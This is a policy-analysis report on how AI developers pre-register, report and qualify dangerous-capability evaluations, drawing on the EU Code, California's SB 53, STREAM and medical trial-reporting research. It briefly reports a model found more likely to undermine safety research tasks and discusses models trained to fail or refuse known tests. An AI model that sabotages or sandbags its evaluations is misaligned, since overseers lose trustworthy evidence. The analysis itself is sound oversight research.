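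In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers from roughly the same period. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

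A gap of 52 percentage points is large, but it has more than one possible cause. Journals may reject ordinary papers with negative results, so some of the difference probably comes from studies that were never published. Researchers may also choose registered reports when they doubt a hypothesis. Because registered reports combine pre-registration with outside review of the plan, the review may explain part of the gap. In psychology, comparisons disagree on whether pre-registration without this review lowers the share of positive results at all. For AI, the regulator's chance to reject a poor plan therefore seems at least as valuable as the date stamp.

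Someone also has to check the published results against the register. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with their protocols or registry entries, and found undeclared discrepancies in 58. The papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes that researchers had specified beforehand, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. Goldacre and colleagues counted any openly declared change as correct.

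The team sent 58 correction letters, but the journals published only 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* argued that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves, which the team had found took between one and seven hours per trial. One trial had three different sets of "pre-specified" outcomes from the same period, spread over two registries and a protocol. Like posting several hashes, this could let researchers choose the set that best suited their results.

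*COMPare* shows that researchers still switch outcomes after registering their trials, even in journals listed as endorsing a reporting standard that forbids it. It did not measure whether the switches made treatments look better, or how much more switching would have happened without registries. But nobody could have counted the discrepancies without the registry entries and protocols.

This evidence from medicine does not transfer directly to AI, because the incentives differ. A drug company usually wants to find an effect, and careless work tends to hide effects, so carelessness often works against the company. An AI developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find nothing, and a small task set, a clumsy prompt or a bug in the scoring software can all help produce that result. Naming the main outcome in advance was the important reform in medicine, but in AI it would leave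 open most of the ways to get a convenient result unless the record also fixes the number of tasks and how much effort goes into eliciting the abilities.

### Proposals for AI evaluations

Several recent proposals would bring parts of this practice to AI. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators agree on capability thresholds while designing a test, so that they don't debate them while running it. The STREAM reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues asks developers to state, at a minimum, what results would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they pre-registered that interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party. Even the minimum would have helped readers of OpenAI's biology results for o3, where it was unclear what score would have crossed the threshold.

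*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a more demanding process. Evaluators would register their hypotheses, methods and decision criteria after building the test but before running it, and would check the scoring code first. They would also write down the score they expect. This is useful because people look harder for bugs when a result is unwelcome, and a developer that expected 50% and got 15% should look for one even though the result is welcome.

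P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until something looks significant. The strong point of *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) is that the researchers registered their plan before the models they would test existed, so nobody could have seen the results in advance. They first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, they registered the data, configurations, scoring rules and exclusions for use on later models. They used the first eligible model to appear, Grok 4.20, for the formal test, then five others for exploratory checks.

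A developer cannot copy this exactly, because it has working versions of its own model throughout training. It could still register its criteria before the final version exists and disclose its pilot results from earlier versions. These academic researchers also had an easier job because they had no product whose release depended on the outcome.

### What the Code and SB 53 settle beforehand

The EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) partly fixes the criteria in advance. For each systemic risk, a company that signs the Code must normally define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if it is. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people find ways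 around. In the arithmetic above, this would mean setting the limit at 30% when the real concern starts at 40%.

The timing is less strict. In the earlier example of a first release on 1 March 2027, the company had until 15 February to approve its framework. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests. A 20-day test that finished on the last working day before the release would have begun on 1 February, so the company could in some cases settle its tiers halfway through testing. It can also update an existing framework later, and although it must record what changed, when and why, the Code does not forbid updating it after seeing the results.

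Some of the Code's reporting duties make up for this. Because the Model Report must include all relevant results, a company that ran five versions of a test should not send the AI Office only the best result. But the company is the first to judge which results are relevant, and it might regard the other four versions as pilots. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. This resembles the minimum that McCaslin and colleagues ask for, except that the company can write the description after the test.

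SB 53 requires less. Under the text adopted by the California Legislature, a large developer must describe in its framework its approach to defining and assessing thresholds, and what would trigger an update. The thresholds don't have to be numerical. A developer can change one after seeing a score, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. But the law does require developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that promised in its framework to pre-register every decisive test would have a legal duty to do so until it changed the framework.

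Neither regime fixes the protocol for individual tests. A company could adopt the tier "completes 40% of realistic network break-ins", which is measurable enough for the Code, and still decide later which prompts and tools to use and how to treat refusals. All five variants in the example would fit that tier's definition.

The problem is worse where the threshold is abstract. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that nobody can directly observe whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so testers use substitutes such as a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. Even after the threshold is fixed, testers can still choose the substitute. Numerical thresholds may have a similar problem. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research involves a factor of two, but whether a model meets it depends on what one measures.

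### Thresholds that changed as models improved

Anthropic's thresholds are among the easiest to track because the company publishes a dated history of its policy. In March 2025, it split its AI research threshold in two, with one level for fully automating entry-level research work and another for dramatically accelerating progress. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. These changes mostly made the policy more specific.

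A change that May is harder to interpret as charitably. The company widened the group of insiders that its stronger security standard did not have to stop. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4 and applied that standard for the first time. Although the change concerned a safeguard rather than a test score, it similarly made a requirement easier to meet shortly before the company had to meet it. The company may have had a sound security reason, but a reader who saw only "we have met our standard" would not have known to ask about the change.

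The larger revision came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had tied capability levels to the protections needed to keep risk acceptable, and had included a commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called it the end of hard commitments and said the company now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to itself. But he credited the company for saying so openly, which he thought much better than quietly changing the policy just before a release.

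Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, made more changes. Anthropic's August risk report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research and the reworded threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. The company therefore assessed its models in August against thresholds it had changed since its last assessment.

This history is consistent with a company moving its thresholds because its models were about to cross them, and also with a company learning which thresholds made sense. Outsiders can't tell which from the changelogs, because both kinds of company would write much the same justification. Knowing whether the company adopted each new threshold before or after it saw the relevant scores would help, but outsiders need dates for both the tests and the policy to work that out.

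Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping some thresholds open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which lists certain worrying capabilities without setting thresholds for them. The company argued that by the time a model has such a capability, there might be evidence that stricter safeguards are unnecessary, for example because the same skill is useful for defence. A threshold fixed in 2023 and never reconsidered would be outdated by now.

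But this argument is about commitments that last for years, and pre-registration of a test need last only a few weeks. Anthropic may well be unable to specify in January which evaluations will matter in December, as it concedes in its current policy, but it knows which test it is about to run. It could write down beforehand what score would worry it, and if it later decided that this was a bad criterion, it could explain why.

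When a threshold changes, the developer could report a verdict under both the old and new wording for at least one release, which would add only a paragraph. If the model passes both, the change didn't affect the verdict. If it passes only the new one, readers know to examine the argument for the change. Anthropic came fairly close to this in August with its admission about significant uplift, the concern behind the old wording of its weapons threshold.

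The company already does something similar for its safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals the company has completed or changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants, outsiders rewarded for finding them. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027, described how it would judge success and said it had "moderate confidence" of meeting the goal. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties it had run between April and September. The criterion, whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", leaves plenty of room for judgement, and Anthropic made that judgement itself. Still, readers can check the comparison against the February wording, which they cannot do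 for most test results in a system card.

### Surprises and known tests

Much of the most valuable safety testing has no hypothesis. For example, someone might experiment with a model for a week and notice that it does something alarming. A rule that counted only registered tests would exclude that finding, and a team that spent its whole budget on registered tests might never discover the behaviour. The Code rightly requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

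Pre-registration allows unplanned tests, as long as the developer labels their results as exploratory. There is also a case for treating alarming exploratory results differently from reassuring ones. If an unplanned test reveals a danger, the developer should take it seriously straight away. If the model fails its registered test but passes a new one devised afterwards, the failure should stand until the developer has registered the new test and the model has passed it again. This approach would produce some false alarms, because a team that runs enough tests will eventually find something frightening by chance. A registered follow-up test can identify these, though it adds a delay.

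A more serious problem is that a developer can train its model for a test it knows in advance. A developer that fixes its 50 break-in tasks in January and tests the model in June has five months to influence the result. It could remove the techniques those tasks require from the training data, or train the model to fail or refuse tasks of that kind. The score might fall from 45% to 30% while the model remained just as capable of break-ins outside the test. This could also happen by accident, if the safety team's training examples resembled the test. So although registering the test earlier makes it harder to choose one after seeing results, it also gives the developer more time to train for it.

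The Code lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show that an evaluation is valid, but a developer that writes its own tasks always knows what they are. An outside evaluator could write the tasks instead, or draw 50 at random from a much larger pool once training has ended. The developer would see a few samples, enough to set a passing score and describe its elicitation effort. Before the test, the evaluator would publish a hash of the task pool and the developer would publish a hash of its criteria, so that neither could change its file after seeing the other's.

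## Do standard reporting templates expose missing evidence?

Most readers see only what a developer writes after testing, not a sealed test plan or an evaluator's pool of tasks. Developers usually write in free prose, where nothing shows that a result is missing. A reporting template sets out a fixed list of items that every risk document should cover, so a reader who knows the list can see which ones a developer left blank. How much missing evidence a template exposes depends on what it lists and whether anyone checks the answers.

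### What a blank field tells a reader

Suppose 20 developers could each test a model's biological abilities with its safeguards switched off. Five never run the test. Of the 15 that do, ten get a reassuring result and publish it. The other five get a worrying result, and only one publishes it.

Someone who reads 20 free-form system cards and finds 11 results for a test, ten of them passes, may conclude that about 91% of tested models pass. The true figure is 67%. The other nine cards are easy to overlook because they don't mention the test.

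If all 20 developers use a template with a line for this test, the reader sees nine blanks. A blank could mean that the developer didn't run the test or that it disliked the result, and here four of the nine developers are withholding a worrying result. A better template would require developers to state why they reported no result. The five that never ran the test could say so truthfully, while the other four would have to admit that they withheld a result or lie. This would stop developers from misleading readers merely by leaving out the result of a listed test.

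A standard reporting template doesn't reveal tests that a developer leaves out entirely. If a developer runs six biology tests and reports four, it could fill in every field for those four and never mention the others. A register of planned tests would reveal the missing two, so templates and pre-registration work better together than either does alone.

### From model cards to STREAM

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents with standard headings for a machine-learning model's basic details, performance and evaluation results. The idea spread widely, but documents with names such as "model card" and "system card" now vary a great deal in what they include about tests for dangerous abilities. Governments have started to work on this. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set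 of practices for a common kind of test in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores its answers.

STREAM, the 2025 standard from McCaslin and colleagues, covers chemical and biological benchmarks in much more detail. One of its designers had already written a checklist for judging reports on weapons-related tests. The three lead authors each extended that checklist separately, merged their drafts and collected comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two real model reports, and the team clarified the wording based on their feedback.

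The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the developer must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model, and what score would rule the danger in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, who wrote the answer key, who graded |
| Elicitation | 3 | Version tested, safeguards active, prompts and tools |
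| Performance | 3 | Average or best score, margin of error, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human comparison group were and how they scored, or why there was none |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results, any disagreements |

Most criteria have a minimum level, worth half a point, and a full level, worth one. To meet the minimum for a human baseline, a developer must report the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, it must also describe how it recruited them. A developer that said only that its model scored "above human average" would get no points.

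STREAM allows developers to report results only from the safeguarded model, but they must label them as such and state whether testers tried to get round the safeguards. Testing both versions is also useful because the safeguarded one doesn't always score lower. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of its o1 model, it scored higher than the version without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model not to refuse may have weakened it, so results from one version don't reliably predict results from the other.

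The information has to be in the model report itself, because few readers will look up a dozen papers to find out what a score of 60% means. If a benchmark's original paper includes human scores, a developer that leaves them out of its own report gets no credit. However, a developer can withhold dangerous details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

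### One reassuring sentence, with the fields filled in

Here is an invented sentence of a kind that could appear in a system card:

> In our tests the model performed below expert level in biology, and we do not believe it gives meaningful help to would-be attackers.

The same developer, with the same test and the same score, might write this if it had to fill in STREAM's main fields:

> We were concerned that the model could help someone with an undergraduate degree in biology to grow a dangerous virus. We gave it 100 short-answer questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong. Two virologists wrote the questions and a third checked the answer key. The model answered 45 correctly (95% confidence interval: 35 to 55). Twelve microbiologists with doctorates, all from one university, averaged 60 with internet access, which the model did not have. We tested the version we are releasing,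 with safeguards on, and asked each question once. It refused 14, which we counted as wrong. We did not try to get round the refusals or test a version without safeguards. We would have added stronger safeguards if the model had scored 60, a threshold we chose after seeing its result. Our safety team had two working days to consider the results before release.

A reader can now calculate that the model correctly answered 52% of the questions it attempted (45 of 86). If it had also answered the other 14 correctly, it would have scored 59, one short of the score that would have changed the decision. The experts also had a search engine and the model did not, which biased the comparison towards the reassuring answer. "No meaningful help" is therefore a much stronger conclusion than the test can support, although none of this shows that the model is dangerous.

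The longer version still doesn't show how the model would score with a search tool and its safeguards off, because nobody ran that test. But a developer that has to write "we did not test a version without safeguards" may decide to test one, which would be more useful than disclosing the gap.

The fields can also make a document more reassuring. If the developer had written that the model scored 38 with safeguards off, a search tool and ten attempts at each question, and that the developer had registered the limit of 60 in advance, readers would have good reason for more confidence than the original sentence could give them.

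The drawback of the rewrite is its length. It is several times as long as the original, even though it covers only one test, and a purchasing manager might well read only the conclusion. *Evaluation Cards* describes a public database of evaluation results that addresses this problem by showing the same record in two forms. Researchers see the list of missing settings, and everyone else sees a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

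### What the EU Code and SB 53 ask for

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald and colleagues, sets out the contents of a Model Report in Measures 7.1 to 7.5. Apart from a few basic facts, a large developer's transparency report under SB 53 consists of summaries:

| Subject | Model Report under the EU Code | Transparency report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
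| The model | Architecture, training, abilities, tendencies, versions, intended behaviour and system prompt (its standing instructions) | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions |
| Case for release | Detailed justification, safety margins, and how the company reached its decision | No separate item |
| Test results | All results relevant to systemic risk | A summary |
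| Test methods | Tasks, scoring, elicitation, and comparison with human baselines where applicable | No separate item |
| Raw evidence | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | None |
| Safeguards | Description and limitations; risk with safeguards in place compared with risk from the fully elicited model | A summary of steps taken under the framework |
| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, or a justification for using none | A summary of how far they took part |

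The Model Report must also include any information the AI Office needs to understand how the model changes the wider risks from AI, such as whether it was trained with a new technique or its written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Smaller companies may give less detail.

The Code's comparison of risks with safeguards and with full elicitation directly addresses the problem of developers testing only the safeguarded model. The Code also covers more than STREAM because it applies to all relevant results, while STREAM's criteria mostly apply to the evaluations a developer has chosen to report. The AI Office would still struggle to detect a test that a company ran and never mentioned.

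The random samples are the least familiar item and possibly the most useful. A score of 36% looks the same whether the model failed at the tasks or a software fault cut off its answers. An official who reads the transcripts may notice the difference. Five transcripts are enough to catch a common fault but not a rare one. If a fault affects a share *p* of the transcripts, the chance that at least one of *n* random samples shows it is:

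1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Five random samples have a 97% chance of including a fault that appears in half the transcripts, a 41% chance if it appears in a tenth of them, and a 10% chance if it appears in one in fifty. With 50 samples, the last two figures rise to more than 99% and 64%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for any test that decides whether a model counts as safe. The company draws the samples itself, so the office also has to trust that they are random.

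SB 53 is much looser. Its operative part sets no standard format, although the California Legislature declared in its findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is required. Developers can use an existing system card, and the law encourages them to match industry best practice but does not require it. A company could cover most of what the law requires on biological risk by writing that it had tested for that risk, that the model had stayed below its threshold and that one outside firm had taken part. It could also report the 14 refusals and the missing search tool, but the list of required contents doesn't mention them.

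The law requires a developer to describe any material it redacts, as far as it safely can, but this requirement doesn't cover a test that the summary never mentioned, because nothing was redacted.

Neither regime requires developers to publish a completed template. SB 53 doesn't require a template at all, and under the Code developers need to send the random samples and the account of the scoring only to the AI Office.

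### How real system cards score

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available at the time. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately and then settled their differences with a third, and the companies had a chance to object.

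At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall tally, and eight of those 16 fully. No report met the other seven. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a specific result that would have overturned its conclusion. Individual tests did worse than the combined figure:

| Report | Test with the most complete reporting | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
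| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 applicable |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | 11 of 23 applicable |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two tests tied | 5 of 19 applicable |

Each of the three companies left out information that at least one of the others reported, which suggests that many omissions had little to do with secrecy or cost. All three used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. Google reported a margin of error but not the human scores, while the other two did the opposite. Each could have added the missing information in a line or two.

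The Gemini report left out human expert scores and compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see only that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. When the analysts added published scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. The virology comparison favored Gemini because the humans had taken a harder version of the test. If a company compares each model only with the one before, each improvement can look small even as the models pass expert level.

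The o3 report shows that a completed field can still mislead. On the virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no improvement. OpenAI stated that it had used a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires the model to find every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI released the report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but it could have warned readers that the format might hide progress.

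Three reports from one season are a small sample, and all three analysts helped write the STREAM standard. The reports came out before the standard, so their scores are a baseline and can't show whether STREAM has had any effect. The analysts had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

*Evaluation Cards* made a much larger count, collecting about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. Of roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had published results. The outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. Most of the results concern general ability rather than danger. Some settings may be in appendices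 that the software did not collect, though a reader who has to search appendices for them is not much better off.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the 2026 card for these two Claude models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because these depended on internal software, private methods or very large computing budgets. All three companies had this problem, though Anthropic gave more information than the other two on how its model compared with competitors' and on contamination, which occurs when a model has been trained on the questions used to test it.

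Comparing the cards over time also showed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. Someone who read only the newest card would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. A fixed template would make the omission obvious by leaving an empty field where the details used to be.

Simula's sharpest criticism is of how Anthropic presented a bad result, a problem that a template would not fix. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks, meaning that the model worked against attempts to test its behaviour. Anthropic included that finding in the card but, by Simula's account, placed it quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Whether a headline is too cheerful is partly a matter of taste,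 but a company can clearly fill in every field and still choose what readers see first. One partial remedy would be a fixed field near the top for results that got worse since the previous model.

### What checklists changed in medicine and biology

Medicine has tried reporting templates for much longer. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, first appeared in 1996, and hundreds of medical journals have endorsed it. In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reviewed 50 evaluations that covered 16,604 trials. They compared trial reports in journals that endorsed the checklist with reports in other journals, using 27 measures of completeness. Reports in the endorsing journals did better on 25 measures, and five of those differences were statistically significant.

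The differences were largest for details of method that readers need to detect bias. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain adequately how staff were kept from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. They were 61% more likely to explain how the researchers had chosen the number of patients, and 59% more likely to describe how they had produced the random sequence. Descriptions of the treatment itself, which researchers would presumably have included anyway, were no better or worse. If AI reporting follows the same pattern, a template will have little effect on the reporting of headline scores but will considerably improve the reporting of items such as refusals and the number of attempts.

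None of those evaluations was a randomised experiment, and journals that endorse checklists may be stricter in other ways. Three members of the review team had also led the development of CONSORT, but Turner and colleagues still judged reporting to be below the desired standard, even in endorsing journals. They also judged endorsement to be weak because journals sent authors no clear message about it.

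*Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, a newer study of 21,041 trials, found a similar pattern. The average share of CONSORT items that researchers reported rose from 27% in 1966 to 1990 to 57% in 2010 to 2024. The improvement is large, but it can't all be credited to the checklist, because reporting was already getting better before 1996 or soon after. Even in the later period, researchers left out more than two in five items on average. Almost 96% of the articles gave the scientific background, but only 16% described the mechanism for allocating patients and 2% gave the location of the trial's protocol.

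The strongest test of a checklist comes from animal research, and it found little improvement in reporting. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2015 into two groups. The journal requested a completed checklist, based on the ARRIVE guidelines for reporting animal experiments, for one group and handled the other as usual. No manuscript in either group complied fully with the guidelines. Compliance improved on only one item, the description of how the animals were kept, where it rose from 52% to 74% of manuscripts.

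Asking authors to complete a form therefore seems to achieve very little on its own. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* notes that reporting at ten Nature journals improved compared with similar journals after a checklist became mandatory. The difference may be how firmly the editors insisted. For AI, that favours the European arrangement, in which an office with legal powers receives the document and can ask for what is missing, provided that its staff read the answers.

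### Boilerplate, and methods that are still changing

Developers could fill in a template with stock phrases such as "We used industry-standard elicitation," which could appear unchanged in every system card for years. The animal research includes examples of this. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* describes three papers that came with completed checklists that did not match their contents. Authors had marked important information about the animals' health and welfare as "not relevant" or left it out.

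McCaslin and colleagues tried to make boilerplate harder to write by asking narrow questions. A prompt such as "describe how the test was developed" invites a stock answer, so they ask instead about the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key and whether anyone checked it. A developer can still answer these questions falsely, but it's difficult to answer them without giving specific information. Randomly sampled transcripts are even harder to turn into boilerplate, since a new model produces new transcripts.

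Forms also take time, and rushed staff are more likely to write boilerplate. *Evaluation Cards* criticises checklists for duplicating work across teams and notes that developers have not widely adopted such documentation. It proposes software that collects what developers already publish and shows readers the gaps. This saves effort, but the software can't extract a number that nobody wrote down. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a developer that has run a rigorous test already knows most of the answers and can give many of them in a few sentences.

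The more serious worry is that a template might entrench today's methods. McCaslin and colleagues note that many biology benchmarks are close to saturation, where models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. They see growing value in uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. But the first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, because its designers lacked the capacity to do more. If regulators made this version compulsory, companies might put their effort into documenting benchmarks well when they should be replacing them.

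*What information should AI evaluators share?*, by the AAIMES Network of government AI institutes, expects evaluators to use templates more often, but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and plan to revise it as methods improve. STREAM also lets developers choose their tests. For example, a company can omit a human baseline if it explains that earlier models already beat the experts.

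Some of the items should last a long time, because whatever tests developers use in five years, readers will still want to know whether the safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried and what result would have changed the decision. Legislators could reasonably put those questions into law and leave the details of grading and answer formats to a standard that researchers can revise every year. The Code's list is already fairly close to this, since it names kinds of information and hardly any specific tests.

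A high score on a reporting template could itself give false reassurance. STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a careful report of a bad test could earn all 28 points. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe, but a customer who sees "fully STREAM-compliant" in a sales brochure is unlikely to have read that warning. The phrase means only that the report gives an expert enough information to find any faults in the test.

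## Do statements of limitations make readers more cautious?

A statement of limitations is supposed to point out the faults in a test, because few readers can find them, even when the developer reports the test fully. Experiments in other fields suggest that readers take little notice of a short list of limitations. A vague warning can make them more cautious, but by about the same amount whether the uncertainty is large or small. The wording of the main conclusion seems to matter more.

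### Disclaimers and useful limitations

"Testing cannot rule out all risks" is true of every model, so a reader learns nothing from it about any particular one. In the earlier set of 100 models, 76 safe models and 14 unsafe ones got reassuring reports, so a reader of any one of these reports should be 84% confident that the model is safe. Adding the sentence to all 90 reports doesn't change that figure.

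Now suppose developers disclose whenever a model ran out of time in many of its tests, and that this happened with 8 of the 76 safe models and 6 of the 14 unsafe ones. Readers should then be only 57% confident (8 out of 14) that a model is safe if its report discloses this limitation, and 89% confident (68 out of 76) if it doesn't. The disclosure makes readers more cautious about the weaker reports and somewhat more confident in the rest, as long as developers disclose the limitation every time it occurs.

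To be useful in this way, a limitation should name the conclusion it weakens, give the direction or size of the possible error, and state what would overturn the conclusion. Here is an invented disclaimer that does none of this:

> No evaluation can rule out every risk, and our tests may not capture everything the model can do.

The same developer could have written:

> We concluded that the model cannot reliably break into an ordinary company network because it completed 15 of 50 simulated break-ins, below our limit of 20. This score is probably too low because we stopped every attempt after eight hours, when ten of the failed attempts were still making progress. With more time, the score could have been anywhere from 15 to 25. However, our simulated networks had no security staff, which made them easier to break into than a real company's network. We will repeat the test with three-day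 attempts by 1 June. If the model then completes 20 or more, we will withdraw this conclusion and switch off its hacking tools for customers we have not vetted.

A customer who plans to let the model run for days at a time can see that the conclusion may not hold for them. The second version also distinguishes a weakness that makes the model look safer than it is from one that makes it look more dangerous than it is. The original disclaimer does not indicate that either weakness exists, or that the first could reverse the conclusion.

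### What the EU Code requires

The EU Code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires a Model Report to include several kinds of limitation. Measure 7.2 requires a company to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case that the risk is acceptable would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.3, the company must explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. It must also describe the limitations of its safety mitigations, such as filters and trained refusals. The Code's example is that training a model on samples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot. The corresponding item on security measures, which protect a model from theft, doesn't mention limitations.

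Written assumptions can help even with weaknesses that nobody has noticed. An engineer can check a sentence such as "this rating assumes that our filters run wherever outsiders can use the model", and doing so could expose a lapse like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

If one of the listed conditions occurs, this is a reason to update the Model Report under Measure 7.6 of the Code. The company must then carry out a full new risk assessment, although it can reuse the parts that are still appropriate. If it no longer finds the risks acceptable, it must act before proceeding, for example by restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. The Code sets no fixed deadline for the update, but the company should complete it within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem.

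However, the company writes the list of conditions, and a precise condition creates more work for it than a vague one. The company can easily argue that a condition like "The model's abilities increase significantly" hasn't been met yet, which is harder to do with "The model completes 20 or more break-ins in three-day attempts". The Code's other grounds for an update partly make up for this, because they apply whatever the company wrote.

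The Code doesn't require companies to quantify each limitation either. They may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate". Their safety margins must allow for uncertainty, but a company could still describe a weakness without estimating how much it might have changed the result.

SB 53 does not require a developer to describe the weaknesses of its tests, the limits of its safeguards or the conditions that would change its conclusion. A developer that leaves these out risks violating only the law's separate ban on misleading statements.

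### What experiments on readers found

The experiments below tested how people read medical research, official statistics and advice from people with something to gain. None used an AI risk document, so they are indirect evidence.

The most closely related evidence is a randomised trial by Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*. They took 30 abstracts that favoured a medical treatment and wrote a limitations section of one or two sentences for each. They then gave 300 clinicians one abstract each, and half of the clinicians received a version with the new section. On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence in the results was 4.4 with the limitations section and 4.6 without it. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and the trial was large enough to make it unlikely that the section lowers average confidence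 by a full point.

These readers were experts, and about half had helped to write a systematic review. They were not very confident to begin with and may have already suspected the usual weaknesses, so a purchasing manager might react more strongly. The limitations were also fairly weak by the standard above. In the example Yavchitz and colleagues printed, the reader learns that the studies were small and unblinded, but not how much this could have exaggerated the benefit. The conclusion that followed was identical in both versions.

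Changing the conclusion does seem to influence readers. The SPIIN trial, reported in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), used abstracts that presented cancer treatments favourably although the treatments had shown no significant benefit on the main outcome. Half of its 300 clinicians read an original abstract and half read a version with this spin removed. Those who read the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval: 0.07 to 1.35). They did so even though they also rated the trial as less rigorous, and so had apparently noticed that something was wrong.

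Effects were larger in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin*, which tested health news stories on 900 people. For stories about pre-clinical research, people who read a version with spin rated the chance of a benefit at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for those who read a neutral version.

These trials do not establish that wording influences readers while statements of limitations have no effect, because they used different abstracts and the confidence intervals for the two effects on clinicians overlap. There is also little research on the subject. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review, found that only two of 35 reports had looked at how spin affects readers. Still, a developer that wants to correct an overconfident impression would do better to rewrite the conclusion than to add two sentences about limitations above it.

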